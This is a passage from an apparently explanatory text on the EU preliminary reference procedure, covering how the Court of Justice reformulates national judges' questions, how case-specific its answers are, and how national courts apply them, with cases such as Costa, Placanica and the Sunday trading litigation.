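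In *Power Talk*, Wallerman Ghavanini (2020) looked for signs that the Court pays attention to these views. She studied 62 judgments on legal procedures and remedies, a field where she expected judges to have firm opinions. In every case the referring court had stated a preference on at least one question. The Court disagreed on 60 of 112 questions (53.6 per cent), so it agreed with the referring courts slightly less often than in Petrić's sample.

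When the Court disagreed with the referring court, it referred to governments' submissions an average of 3.3 times per judgment, compared with 1.4 times when it agreed, and it cited the Commission about twice as often. It also made substantive changes to 55 per cent of the questions, compared with 40 per cent when it agreed. It mentioned the referring court's view in only a third of the judgments that went against that view, compared with 43 per cent of those that accepted it. Wallerman Ghavanini concludes that the Court notices disagreement but tends to avoid confronting it, by changing the question or by appealing to the support of others.

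Another possible explanation for the comparison is that a badly framed question might lead the Court both to reword it and to reach a conclusion the judge hadn't expected. In that case the Court would have reworded the question because it was poor, not to avoid a conflict. She checked whether the two groups differed in other respects, such as the level of the referring court and the number of governments taking part, and found nothing noteworthy. But every order in her sample, and every order whose answers Petrić compared, contained a stated view, so neither study can show whether the Court would have answered differently if the judge had given none.

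A provisional answer is useful to the Court even if it changes no outcomes, because it shows how the judge reads the rule and often which step in the reasoning is causing the doubt. But it may also lead the Court to tie its reply more closely to the case. Krommendijk lists the provisional answer among the ways a judge can obtain a more detailed ruling.

### Who else describes the facts

The referring judge's account is the main one, but others can add to it or dispute it. Passalacqua and Costamagna find that some have more opportunity to do so than others.

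The parties can sometimes influence the order before the national court sends it. In Ireland, judges let them write the first draft, so the Court of Justice receives a version of the facts that both sides accept. Once the case is before the Court, the parties have two months to submit written observations. Everyone files at the same time, without seeing what the others have written, and can respond only at a hearing, if the Court holds one. In about a third of cases the parties submit nothing.

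In *Celaj*, for example, the defendant faced up to four years in prison for entering Italy despite an entry ban. The Italian judge suspected that such a sentence conflicted with the EU directive on returning migrants and referred the question. Neither the defendant nor his lawyer submitted anything. Five governments and the Commission supported the Italian law, and the Court agreed with them. Nobody presented the opposing argument, though Passalacqua and Costamagna admit that the Court might have ruled the same way if someone had. The ruling also applied to many migrants who had no part in the case.

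In another case, *Chain*, a worker in Cyprus sought unpaid social security contributions from his employer. He learned from journalists that the national court had referred his case to the Court of Justice. The same law firm had represented both sides. He tried to stop the proceedings, but the Court of Justice closed the case only when the Cypriot court withdrew its request.

Governments are better placed because they hear about every reference, have specialist lawyers, and often share information with one another about new cases. They can supply facts that no national judge would have. In *Defrenne II*, a case about equal pay, the United Kingdom and Ireland sent the Court tables and surveys on what back pay would cost, and the Court decided that its ruling should not apply retroactively. The Court can also use the information against the government that provides it. Italy submitted statistics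 on foreign-language assistants at its universities, and the Court used them to find that Italy was discriminating against foreign workers.

The Commission takes part in every case. At least one of its lawyers must know the language of the case, so the Commission can read the untranslated file. It may also have investigated the same national law already. Empirical studies cited by Passalacqua and Costamagna find that the Court follows the Commission more than it follows any other participant. Companies and campaign groups outside the national case have no right to be heard. The Court established this in the 1960s when it refused to let an energy company, Edison, intervene in *Costa v ENEL*.

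The Court usually keeps to the referring judge's account when somebody challenges it. In a dispute about Greek ferries, the Greek government denied that a national law required shipowners to obtain authorisation. The Court said it relied in principle on the referring court's description, then examined the law and agreed with that description. There are exceptions. In *Lourenço Dias*, governments convinced the Court that six of a Portuguese judge's eight questions were irrelevant to the case. In *Lexel*, a Swedish tax case that Krommendijk discusses, the tax agency said at the hearing that the disputed rule had a broader purpose than the one reported in the order, and the Court relied on that statement when it ruled against Sweden.

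In 2023, Passalacqua and Costamagna could not tell how often such things happen because the documents in these cases were not public. For cases closed after 1 September 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) now publishes the written observations unless their author objects. Researchers can compare many of these observations with the order and the judgment to see where a fact came from.

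## Why does the Court of Justice reformulate questions, and what does that change?

The Court of Justice often rewords a national judge's question before answering it, so even a judge who words a question carefully may get an answer to a different one. Lawyers call this reformulation. The Court has done it since the early years of the reference procedure, and an early statement of its power to do so comes from a dispute over an electricity bill.

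### An order without a question

At the end of 1962, Italy nationalised its electricity industry and transferred the companies' assets to a new public body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a customer who also owned shares in one of the companies, came before a Milan judge in a dispute over an invoice. He argued that the nationalisation law infringed four articles of the treaty establishing the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The judge noted the allegation, stayed the case and sent the file to the Court of Justice with an order that did not contain a question.

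In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Italian government objected that the national judge was really asking whether an Italian law complied with the treaty. The Court of Justice agreed that it could not rule on that, but it claimed the "power to extract from a question imperfectly formulated by the national court" whatever concerned the interpretation of the treaty. The Commission had suggested much the same in its submission.

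The judges then supplied the missing question themselves by asking whether the four articles gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect and, if so, what the articles meant. They found that Costa could not rely on two of the articles. Of the other two, one prohibited new rules that treated people from other member states more harshly than a country's own nationals when they set up a business. The other prohibited new commercial monopolies that discriminated between nationals of different member states. The Milan judge still had to decide whether electricity was a product that could play an effective part in trade between those states.

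*Costa* is famous for establishing that Community law takes precedence over national law. The Court made that point in reply to another objection from the Italian government, not in response to the Milan judge's order. The government had argued that a judge who had to apply national law could not use the reference procedure at all.

The Court would probably reject such an order today, because it now insists that judges state their questions and their reasons for doubt. But it still extracts questions of interpretation from questions about something else. A policy owner could do this too. If an agent asked, "Must we refund this customer?", the owner could instead answer whether one test run counts as use.

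### The usual formula

In a modern judgment, the Court quotes the national judge's question and later gives its own version, which typically begins "the referring court asks, in essence, whether". In this version, the Court names an EU provision and asks whether that provision "must be interpreted as meaning" something, or whether it "precludes" a certain kind of national law. The Court usually turns the same words into a statement in the formal ruling at the end, so it drafts much of its answer when it rewords the question.

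Many reformulated questions refer to national legislation "such as that at issue". The Court may not declare that a particular Italian law breaches EU law, but it may say that EU law precludes legislation of that kind. Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer also determines whether the national law is compatible with EU law. The Court sometimes named the national law in its formal ruling in the past, but Lenaerts and colleagues describe this as rarer now. They also note that objections by governments and parties routinely fail if the only ground is that the question concerns national law, because the Court can reword the question.

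### *Placanica* before and after

The British bookmaker Stanley took bets in Italy through more than 200 agencies, where customers could send their bets to its computer in the United Kingdom. Italian law required bookmakers and their agents to have a licence and a police authorisation, which only licence holders could get. When Italy awarded licences in 1999, it excluded companies whose individual shareholders were not always identifiable. Stanley could not bid because shares in its parent group traded on the London stock exchange. Three people who ran agencies for Stanley, including Massimiliano Placanica, then faced criminal charges for collecting bets without authorisation, which carried a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

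Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation had recently held that the betting legislation was compatible with the treaty. Judges in two lower courts, at Larino and Teramo, doubted this, and each court referred a question.

In *Placanica* (2007), the Court of Justice restated the two questions as one. It asked whether the freedom to set up a business in another member state and the freedom to provide services there precluded betting legislation "such as that at issue" that contained certain elements. The table sets out those elements, with the questions and answers paraphrased.

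| Element | What the Italian judges asked | The Court's version | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and police authorisation | No separate question | Do the freedoms preclude these requirements? | The requirements restrict both freedoms. National judges must decide whether limiting the number of operators genuinely helps to prevent crime. |
| Award of licences | Teramo: may a state exclude certain foreign bidders, later repeal the exclusion, and leave the old licences in place? | Do they preclude a tender that excludes companies whose shareholders are not always identifiable? | Yes. They preclude legislation that excludes companies with shares on regulated markets. |
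| Criminal penalties | Larino: is the criminal provision compatible with the treaty, and does it apply to Mr Placanica? Teramo: may the state go on prosecuting people who work with the excluded bidders? | Do they preclude criminal penalties for breaking these rules? | Yes, for people who could not get a licence or authorisation because the state unlawfully refused it. |

In paragraph 37 of its judgment, the Court of Justice said that it could not answer the Larino judge's question "in the terms in which it is framed". It could still explain the treaty in enough detail for the judge to decide whether the Italian law was compatible with it. The answer does not name Mr Placanica, but it refers to "persons such as the defendants", so the judge can have had little doubt about what it meant for Mr Placanica. In this respect, the rewording changed the question's form more than its substance.

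The Court accepted that the Teramo question concerned the treaty and was admissible as it stood, but still reworded it so that one answer would cover all three defendants.

The Larino judge had pointed to a conflict between the Court's earlier betting judgment, *Gambelli*, and the ruling of Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation. The Court left this conflict out when it reworded the question. Its answer plainly contradicted the Italian ruling, but the Court did not say in its formal ruling that Italy's senior judges had misread the treaty.

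### Other ways to change a question

In *Placanica*, the Court turned a question about national law into one about EU law and merged questions from different judges. The Court can also make a question more abstract. Szpunar's guide for judges gives the example of *Alchaster*, which came from the Irish Supreme Court.

The United Kingdom wanted Ireland to surrender a man so that it could prosecute him for terrorist offences. The rules on early release from prison had become stricter since the alleged offences. He argued that his surrender would therefore breach Article 49(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Irish judges had already rejected a parallel argument under the European Convention on Human Rights.

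The Irish judges' question listed eight considerations, including that British courts had found the new rules compatible with the Convention when applying them to existing prisoners, and that the United Kingdom could be expected to comply with any ruling of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court of Justice kept only a few of the eight, mainly the general guarantees that the United Kingdom offered and the man's right to complain to the human rights court. It also dropped two other articles of the Charter that the Irish judges had mentioned. A judge in another country can use the shorter version more easily, because it isn't tied to a list of circumstances that may never occur together again.

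The Court can also address points that the national court did not raise. In a Dutch asylum case, the judges asked only about the right to an effective remedy. The Court answered that question and also reminded them of two other principles of EU law that apply to national procedures.

Some reformulations change the kind of question. Antón (2015), in *The Reformulation of the Questions Referred to the CJEU*, notes that earlier writers, mainly French, had catalogued cases in which the Court turned a question about the interpretation of EU law into one about its validity, or the reverse.

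The Court can sometimes help without rewording the question. In a case involving Italy's education ministry, a judge asked whether one paragraph of the treaty article on free movement of workers was valid in light of the others. The Court has no power to review the validity of the treaties, so it declared the question inadmissible. But Lenaerts and colleagues report that it explained how the paragraphs fit together.

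They also mention that the Court sometimes rewords a question only implicitly, through the way it answers, as in *Braathens Regional Aviation*. A search for the words "in essence" will miss these cases, so finding them requires comparing the judgment with what the national judge originally wrote.

### Is it more than a drafting habit?

In *‘The referring court asks, in essence’*, Šadl and Wallerman Ghavanini (2019) compiled a dataset of orders for reference and the judgments that answered them. They compared the two to examine a common claim in the legal literature that the Court rewords questions to clarify them and to bring them within the scope of EU law.

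Researchers have found that the Court of Justice routinely rewords questions, and that this is more than a drafting convention. They describe it as part of how the Court decides cases. They see its main function as neutralising conflicts and "Europeanising" disputes, which roughly means treating a national dispute as one about EU law.

In both *Costa* and *Placanica*, a national judge asked the Court to choose between a national law and the treaty, and the Court reformulated the question as one about what the treaty meant. In *Placanica*, the Court also omitted its disagreement with a national supreme court from the reformulated question.

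Antón goes further, arguing from several judgments on direct taxation (taxes on income and profits) that rewording questions is not neutral, because it lets the Court pursue its own integration agenda where EU legislation is lacking. The EU has harmonised little of this area, so national judges often have to test their country's tax rules against broad treaty freedoms.

This is possible, but the Court's motives are hard to establish from the rewording alone. Even if the Court only wanted to give usable answers, it would restate tax questions in terms of EU law, because it has no authority to interpret anything else. Cases are more telling when the original question was already answerable and the new version led to a different kind of answer. The Teramo question in *Placanica* was already answerable, but rewording it hardly changed the kind of answer, since the Court still dealt with the judges'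 main concerns.

### Two questions, one and a half answers

*When Two Preliminary Questions Result in One and Half Answers* (Eliantonio and Favilli, European Papers, 2020) describes two asylum cases that show what can go wrong. In March 2017, the Dutch Council of State was hearing the appeal of a Russian asylum seeker who had lost in a lower court. It asked the Court whether EU law required such an appeal to suspend the decision against him automatically. In May 2018, before the Court had replied, a court in Milan asked much the same about Italian appeals.

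The Milan judges had a second question. Under Italian law, an asylum seeker could ask for a suspension during the appeal, but the request went to the court that had just rejected the claim. To grant it, that court had to find serious doubts about its own decision. In ordinary civil cases, a threat of irreparable harm was enough.

The judges suspected that this breached the right to an impartial judge. They also relied on the principle of equivalence, under which a country may not give claims based on EU law worse procedures than similar domestic claims. Finally, they asked whether they could interpret the Italian rule in a way that avoided the problem.

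On 26 September 2018, the Court told the Dutch judges that EU law does not require automatic suspension in a second round of appeal. It added, without having been asked, that any procedure for temporary protection must respect equivalence and effectiveness, and that the national court should check this. The next day it gave the Milan judges largely the same answer in a reasoned order, the short form it uses when earlier rulings already settle the matter.

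The Court did not address impartiality or say whether the judges could reinterpret the Italian rule. It left them to decide whether the rule breached the principle of equivalence, although they had already explained in detail why they thought it did. Eliantonio and Favilli point out that the Court has assessed equivalence itself in other cases, so it could have said more.

They suspect that haste contributed. The Milan judges had used the urgent procedure, and the Court's summer break began soon after their request arrived. The Court could respond quickly through the pending Dutch case, and the two references looked more alike than they were because they shared a question.

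The answer did little to settle Italian practice. In November 2018, the Milan court applied the rule strictly in the original case and, nine days later, read it generously in another. It did not analyse equivalence in either decision, and other Italian courts also disagreed about the rule. Eliantonio and Favilli do not claim to know how often this happens.

Rewording is much easier to defend when, as in *Placanica*, the original question is inadmissible and the new version keeps the point the national judge was unsure about. The Court could not answer the Larino judge's question as written. Without rewording, the judge would have had to start again or decide alone while Mr Placanica faced a possible prison sentence. The Milan judges, by contrast, had asked something the Court could answer, at least in part, and the rewording removed the part specific to their case.

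Reformulation can also disadvantage people outside the referring court. The parties and governments write their observations on the question as referred, and they may not see the Court's version until the Advocate General's opinion or the judgment. If the Court adds a point, a government with useful information on that point may have had no reason to submit it. This was not much of a problem in *Costa*, where the Italian government, ENEL and the Commission had all argued about what the four articles meant.

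### Asking the judge for clarification

Article 101 of the Rules of Procedure lets the Court ask the referring court for clarification before it answers. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, the Court can use this to clear up facts and points of national law. It can also put questions to the government concerned, usually in an informal letter from the Registrar.

The national judge may be unable to answer the Court's request for information. In *Medipac-Kazantzidis*, procedural obstacles prevented a Greek court from replying, so the Court held a hearing and obtained the information from the Greek government. This saved the reference, but the Court relied on a government with an interest in the outcome for information it had first sought from a neutral judge.

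The Court decides whether to hear the referring judge during the procedure. Eliantonio and Favilli cite two judges, Prechal and de Werd, who have both observed that no rule ensures that it does. Before issuing a reasoned order, for example, the Court must hear the Advocate General but not the judge who asked the question. Eliantonio and Favilli suggest letting the referring judge comment at that point.

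In the Milan case, the Court could have sent the judges the Dutch ruling and asked whether it answered both of their questions. Its Registry already sends similar letters about earlier judgments, as it did in *Solak* and *Herst*. Waiting for a reply would have delayed an urgent case, perhaps by a few weeks, while the asylum seeker remained at risk of removal. But the judges could have explained that the Dutch case did not involve a court assessing doubts about its own decision.

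## How often does the Court of Justice go beyond interpretation?

Once the Court of Justice has settled on a question, it can explain what the rule means and stop there, or continue until the national judge has nothing left to decide. Lawyers have long complained that it goes too far, but for decades nobody counted how often. Krommendijk found several confident estimates in the older literature. Jacobs, the former Advocate General, thought the Court essentially resolved "an extremely high proportion" of cases. In 2000, the legal scholar Rasmussen put the share at more than two thirds but offered no evidence.

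### Outcome, guidance and deference

Tridimas (2011), in *Constitutional review of member state action*, sorted preliminary rulings into outcome, guidance and deference cases, based on how much each ruling leaves to the national court.

In an outcome case, the Court gives the national court a ready-made solution. In *Caixa Bank*, the Court held that France's ban on banks paying interest on current accounts breached the freedom to set up a business in another member state. *Grundig Italiana* concerned an Italian law that cut the time limit for reclaiming certain unlawful taxes from five years to three and gave people with older claims 90 days to sue. The Court could have ruled only that 90 days was too short, but it also set a minimum of six months, which Tridimas describes as a rare and somewhat surprising piece of judicial legislation. The ruling settled this point in the Italian dispute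 and gave other countries a figure they could use.

*Familiapress* is a guidance case. Austria banned newspapers from offering prizes for solving crosswords and other puzzles, which made it harder to sell German papers there. The Austrian government argued that small publishers could not afford prizes and might go out of business. The Court accepted that protecting a diverse press could justify the ban if the ban was proportionate, meaning that it restricted trade no more than necessary. It left that decision to the Austrian judge but listed what to examine, including whether papers with prizes competed with small publishers, whether the chance of winning would persuade readers to switch, and whether a paper advertised the prize on its front page.

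In a deference case, the Court answers so generally that the national court has to work out most of the answer itself. The standard example is the Court's early case law on British shops that opened on Sundays and claimed that the ban on Sunday trading restricted imports. Tridimas calls these rulings "somewhat unhelpful". British courts asked again, and in 1992 the Court itself applied the rule on import restrictions to the ban.

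One ruling can combine these approaches. In *Petersen*, a German law stopped dentists from treating patients under the public insurance scheme after the age of 68. It was unclear whether the purpose was to protect patients from ageing dentists, to control spending, or to make room for younger dentists. The Court left the German judge to identify the purpose, but explained whether each one could justify the law. Protecting patients could not, because older dentists could still treat people privately. Controlling public spending could. Making room for younger dentists could if the German judge found that there were too many dentists or a risk of too many.

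This seems a good way to answer when the interpreter lacks a fact or the authority to settle it. The German judge received a usable answer for every likely finding, and the Court did not have to guess which finding was right.

### Krommendijk's 55 judgments

Krommendijk wanted to know what the Court does in ordinary cases, not only famous ones, so he examined all 55 judgments it gave between 1 January 2020 and 22 March 2021 on references from Ireland, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Greece. He left out the countries that refer the most questions, such as Germany, Italy and Spain, to keep the work manageable.

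He put each judgment into one of three categories. A case-tailored judgment leaves the national court little or no room to decide for itself, while an abstract judgment only interprets EU law. He calls the rest intermediate.

He started with rough signs that a judgment was case-tailored. One was stock phrases such as "in the present case" or "it is for the referring court to ascertain". Another was that only three judges had decided the case, without an Advocate General's opinion, because the Court handles routine questions this way. He then read the judgments closely, along with any opinions and academic commentary. Where he could, he also read the national court's final decision. He took a very short decision as a sign that the Court of Justice had already settled the dispute.

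In the text of the article, he reports 25 abstract, 15 intermediate and 15 case-tailored judgments. His table lists them one by one, and the rows give a slightly different total:

| Country | Judgments | Abstract | Intermediate | Case-tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 26 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Sweden | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ireland | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Czech Republic | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
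| Total | 55 | 25 | 14 | 16 |

The text also swaps the Dutch and Irish figures. The table shows that 5 of 9 Irish cases and 14 of 26 Dutch cases were abstract. These slips do not affect his main result, that the Court went beyond pure interpretation in 30 of the 55 judgments. But nearly half of those 30 are in the intermediate category. The Court all but decided the case in only 15 or 16 judgments, a little over a quarter of the 55.

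Krommendijk also compared judgments on regulations, which apply directly in every member state, with judgments on directives, which each state has to turn into national law. He found that 13 of 21 judgments on regulations were abstract, compared with 10 of 26 on directives (his table lists 27). The difference is plausible because a question about a directive usually involves some national law, but the numbers are small and the gap could be due to chance. He also coded *KS*, the Irish case about asylum applicants' access to work, as a regulation case, although it was mainly about a directive. Recoding it as a directive case narrows the gap slightly.

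The totals make the judgments look easier to classify than they are. Krommendijk acknowledges that counting stock phrases does not work. He found six in a judgment he considers abstract, on the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States, and none in a Swedish judgment he considers tailored to the case.

In the Swedish case, *Stim and SAMI*, the Court held that a company that hires out cars with radios is not communicating music to the public and so doesn't need permission from the copyright holders. Krommendijk treats this as applying an established definition to one set of facts. But the answer covers every company in the EU that hires out cars with radios, so another reader could reasonably call it an interpretation. Krommendijk also takes the absence of an Advocate General's opinion as a sign that the case was routine, although he cites the opinion that Advocate General Szpunar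 gave in it. He doesn't report having a second person classify the same judgments, so it is hard to know how many would change category.

### Free movement cases

The other large count covers a longer period but a narrower field. In *The Rise of Deference*, Zglinski (2018) studied challenges to national restrictions on the free movement of goods, workers, services or capital, or on the freedom to set up a business. He read all the judgments from roughly every fifth year between 1974 and 2013. To study how work was divided between courts, he used the 160 preliminary references in which at least one of these freedoms applied.

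Zglinski counted the Court as applying the law only when it conclusively decided whether the national measure was lawful and left the national judge no part in reviewing it. Giving the judge a detailed list of points to consider still counted as interpretation. Even by this fairly strict test, the Court applied the law in 117 of the 160 cases, or 73 per cent. These include some cases in which the Court found a breach, or no breach, without examining whether the measure was justified and proportionate, because they also left the national judge with nothing to review.

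In the other 43 cases, the Court left at least part of the review to the national judge, usually with guidelines. It handed over the whole assessment without any guidance in only six.

The Court has become more willing to leave decisions to national judges. Zglinski found no examples in 1974, but by 2013 the Court did so in 40 per cent of cases. The overall figure of 73 per cent therefore describes four decades of case law better than it describes the Court's recent practice.

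Zglinski's 73 per cent and Krommendijk's figure of just over a quarter come from different mixes of cases, so comparing them doesn't show that the Court had become restrained. All of Zglinski's cases were challenges to national rules, which invite the Court to say whether the rule may stand. Krommendijk included every area of EU law. Only five judgments in his table are mainly about the treaties, and just one of those is abstract.

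Zglinski and Krommendijk also classify some rulings differently. When the Court says that a law appears to be proportionate but that the national judge must check, Zglinski counts this as leaving the decision to the national judge, with a "tendency", while Krommendijk would probably call it case-tailored. This affects only four of Zglinski's 160 cases, so it cannot explain much of the difference, but the two were not measuring quite the same thing.

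### What makes an answer specific?

Some subjects hardly allow a general answer. When an importer and a customs office disagree about which tariff heading covers a product, the judge needs to know where that product belongs. In *Rensen Shipbuilding*, the duty on imported ship hulls depended on whether they were for seagoing or inland vessels. The Court complained that the Dutch order for reference contained too few facts, but it examined the facts anyway. It relied on expert statements that ships of this size could sail only within about 21 nautical miles of the coast in bad weather, and concluded that they were not seagoing. In such cases, the Court regularly says that its task is to give the national court criteria and not to classify the product itself, but Krommendijk thinks it plainly does classify the product.

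The Court also often goes beyond interpretation in VAT cases. In *Stichting Schoonzicht*, a Dutch foundation built seven apartments, deducted the VAT on the building costs and then let four of them exempt from VAT. The Court went through these facts and concluded that the tax office could reclaim some of the deducted VAT.

Questions about whether national law complies with EU law also tend to produce specific answers. *Varkens in Nood* was a dispute about enlarging a pig farm. Dutch law let people go to court only if they had taken part in the earlier permit procedure. The Court discussed what the relevant environmental treaty meant for "a person such as LB", one of the people in the case, and considered whether the Dutch restriction was proportionate.

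The Court of Justice often decides whether a national measure is proportionate, although in theory that question is for national judges because the answer depends heavily on facts. The Court said so itself in one of the Sunday trading cases. Of the 79 free movement cases in which Zglinski found a proportionality test, the Court carried out the whole test alone in 41 and decided at least part of it in 69.

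The Court tends to answer more generally when it rules on the validity of an EU act or a basic principle, such as the primacy of EU law over national law, or when it interprets a provision for the first time. In criminal matters, it usually avoids discussing the evidence. A court in Amsterdam asked whether it should refuse all surrenders to Poland because Polish courts were no longer independent. The Court replied that judges must still examine each person's situation, and did not discuss the two suspects in the case.

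Tridimas adds practical reasons why the Court may give a general answer. It may be unable to carry out the economic analysis a case needs, or may lack local knowledge, such as what an average consumer would find confusing. The judges may also agree on a principle but not on what it means for the case, though nobody can test this suggestion directly because their deliberations are secret. The wording of the question also matters, as *BONVER WIN* and *AFMB* showed.

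The Court may also have strategic reasons for deferring to others. López Zurita and Brekke (2024), in *A Spoonful of Sugar*, found that it is more likely to defer when it expands EU law, which suggests that it may make a new principle easier to accept by letting someone else apply it. They also found that it is less likely to defer when it declares a national measure incompatible with EU law. This is not very surprising, since such a ruling has already decided the main point.

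In *ERT*, for example, the Court held for the first time that member states must respect fundamental rights when they rely on an exception to EU law, but gave the referring court almost no guidance on what this meant. *Köbler* is a counterexample. The Court decided both that a state can be liable for mistakes by its own supreme courts and that the Austrian court's mistake was not serious enough for liability. Tridimas thinks this outcome made the new principle easier to accept, because it showed that states would rarely have to pay.

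### "Subject to verification by the referring court"

The Court often ends a detailed analysis by saying that the referring court must verify it. This preserves the official division of work, but the analysis may leave the referring court very little to verify.

The Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether capsules and drops taken by mouth, which erotica shops sold as aphrodisiacs, counted as food, because the seller wanted to charge the reduced rate of VAT. The Court of Justice replied that a product with no nutrients, or a negligible amount, is not food. It said that this appeared to be true of these aphrodisiacs but "is a matter for the referring court to ascertain". A Dutch commentator described the judgment as a "no-brainer" for the Supreme Court, which had little choice but to repeat it.

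This answer's statement about nutrients is a general rule that a judge could use for other pills and drops. Its remark about these particular aphrodisiacs added little, because anyone who knew what was in the capsules could have worked it out from the rule. Without the remark, the answer would have looked more abstract, but the Supreme Court would probably have reached the same result.

In *K.M.*, the same kind of phrase covered a much larger judgement. Irish law required courts to order forfeiture of the catch and gear, in addition to a fine, when they convicted a ship's master of certain fishing offences. The Irish Court of Appeal asked whether this was proportionate. The Court of Justice said that the Irish judges should decide, but indicated that forfeiture seemed necessary to remove the profit from the offence and seemed to deter people. It left the Irish judges some room to consider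 the overall level of the penalties. But they had asked because they were unsure about proportionality, and the Court had told them most of what it thought about that question.

Sometimes the Court leaves the national court real work to do. In *Köln-Aktienfonds Deka*, a German investment fund wanted a refund of Dutch dividend tax, which the Netherlands gave only to funds that distributed their profits to investors. The Court told the Dutch Supreme Court to identify the main purpose of this condition and mentioned two purposes that might justify it. The answer depended on the Dutch tax system as a whole, which the Dutch judges knew much better than the Court did.

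Mancini, a former judge at the Court, wrote that it leads the national judge by the hand "as far as the door", and that crossing the threshold is then child's play. This describes the aphrodisiacs case fairly. The formula alone does not show whether it describes other cases fairly, because that depends on what the national judge could still discover that would change the result.

### Two unfair contract terms

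An EU directive protects consumers from unfair terms in contracts that they did not negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. The Court has interpreted this definition in two well-known cases, and went much further in the first.

In *Océano Grupo* (2000), people in Spain had bought encyclopaedias on instalment plans. Their contracts required any dispute to go to the courts in Barcelona, where the sellers were based but none of the buyers lived. The Court held that a term of this kind was unfair.

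In *Freiburger Kommunalbauten* (2004), a German couple had agreed to buy a parking space in a car park that a municipal company was going to build. They had to pay the full price before the work was finished, but the company provided a bank guarantee in case it failed to build the car park or built it badly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether the payment term was unfair. This time the Court of Justice said it could interpret the general criteria for unfairness but could not apply them to a particular term.

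The Court explained that it could call the Barcelona term unfair without looking at the rest of the contract or at Spanish law, because the term benefited only the seller. The parking space term had advantages and disadvantages, and to weigh them a judge would need to know what protection German law gave a buyer who had paid early.

Whether other facts about the case could change the answer is a more useful test than whether the Court is interpreting or applying a rule. The Court arguably applied the directive in *Océano Grupo*, but it could do so safely because no other facts could have changed the answer. The same test would work for a returns policy. A policy owner can say that running a coffee machine for two weeks counts as use without knowing anything else about the customer, but may need the warehouse's report to say whether a scratched machine is still fit to sell as new.

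The Court has mostly kept to the approach it took in *Freiburger Kommunalbauten*. In *Dexia Nederland* (2021), which Krommendijk counts as abstract, it again told Dutch judges to decide for themselves whether a term was unfair. But in a 2020 case about a tenant who had sublet social housing, the Court gave more specific guidance.

### What the General Court has taken over

Several of the subjects that produce specific answers now belong to the General Court. The six areas that the CJEU transferred in October 2024 are:

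- VAT
- excise duties
- the Customs Code
- the tariff classification of goods
- compensation and assistance for passengers
- trading in greenhouse gas emission allowances.

In Krommendijk's table, 11 of the 55 judgments were about VAT, customs or tariff classification. Six of these were case-tailored, compared with ten of the other 44. All six were about VAT or tariff classification, while the three judgments on the Customs Code were abstract. This roughly suggests that the transfer moved a good deal of application to the General Court, but also some questions about what the rules mean.

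The General Court follows the same procedural rules as the Court of Justice, so in principle it too should interpret the law and leave the national court to apply it. If a case needs a decision of principle likely to affect the unity or consistency of EU law, the treaty allows the General Court to send it back to the Court of Justice. After the General Court rules, the First Advocate General has one month to propose that the Court of Justice review the ruling, which is an exceptional procedure.

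These safeguards depend on someone noticing that a question about particular facts is also a question about the rule, as it was in the bird strike case. A similar case today would go to the General Court if it concerned only passenger compensation.

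## What happens when the answer returns to the court that must apply it?

Most preliminary rulings cause the national court no trouble. *National Courts and Preliminary References to the Court of Justice* (Krommendijk, 2021), a study of Dutch, Irish and British courts, reports that in Britain and Ireland the parties often agreed on the result after reading the ruling and gave the judge an order to sign. The less typical cases below show what can go wrong when the Court of Justice leaves too much open, rules on the facts, or misunderstands the question.

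### The Sunday trading cases

The Shops Act 1950 made it a crime for most shops in England and Wales to open on Sundays. Binder (1993), in *The Sunday Trading Ban in the United Kingdom*, quotes a critic who complained that its exceptions let shops sell gin but not baby food. B&Q, a chain of do-it-yourself shops, opened anyway. When local councils took it to court, it argued that the ban reduced its sales of imported goods and so restricted trade between member states.

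In *Torfaen* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a ban on Sunday trading was lawful if its effects on trade did not exceed "the effects intrinsic to rules of that kind". It left national courts to decide, as a question of fact, whether a ban's effects went further. But it was not obvious what a judge should measure or how to identify effects beyond those intrinsic to a Sunday trading ban.

In the High Court in July 1990, B&Q argued that lifting the restrictions could raise retail sales by 2 per cent. Mr Justice Hoffmann refused to weigh lost trade against the value of a free Sunday, which he thought was Parliament's job. He asked only whether one could reasonably believe that the aim justified the loss of trade and that no milder measure would achieve that aim. He thought one could, and granted the councils an injunction. Shortly afterwards, Shrewsbury Crown Court found that a less restrictive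 law could achieve the same aim, and allowed an appeal by B&Q.

The two courts were considering the same Act, but they seem to have disagreed mainly about how strictly a judge should review Parliament's choice, which is a question about what EU law requires. If so, the Court in *Torfaen* had left national courts to do part of the interpretation as well as the application. It might have prevented the conflict by adding a sentence on how strict the review should be, even without saying anything about the British ban.

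Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, reports that in October 1990 the Attorney General was asked to give guidance so that courts could enforce the Act consistently. He replied that it would be improper for him to guide the courts, and that Hoffmann's judgment was clear anyway.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made a new reference in 1991. By then the Court of Justice had ruled that two similar laws on Sunday work did not restrict trade excessively. The Lords asked whether those rulings also settled the British case. If not, they asked whether it was obvious without evidence that the ban did not go too far. If that was not obvious, they asked which criteria and evidence a judge should use to decide.

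The European Court of Justice held in *Stoke-on-Trent and Norwich City Council v B & Q plc* (1992) that the treaty did not prohibit the ban. It said it had all the information it needed and that the assessment could not vary with the findings of individual courts. It therefore never answered the question about criteria and evidence, though an answer might have helped judges with other laws.

The Court's reason for deciding the point itself is persuasive here. The Act applied to every shop in the country, so its validity should not have depended on which statistics a retailer showed to which judge. The same reasoning would not work for the German parking space contract, where other facts could change the answer.

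### Arsenal's scarves

Matthew Reed had sold football souvenirs for decades, including scarves with the word "Arsenal" on them. A notice on his stall said they were not official products. Arsenal Football Club, which owned the trade mark, sued him.

The club argued that EU law stopped other traders from using its mark on the same kinds of goods, with a few exceptions that did not apply. Reed argued that he infringed the mark only if buyers took it as a sign of who had supplied the goods. Mr Justice Laddie illustrated the difference with a firm that registers a question mark as its trade mark for paper goods. Anyone who published a book called "How am I doing?" would infringe that mark on the club's view but not on Reed's.

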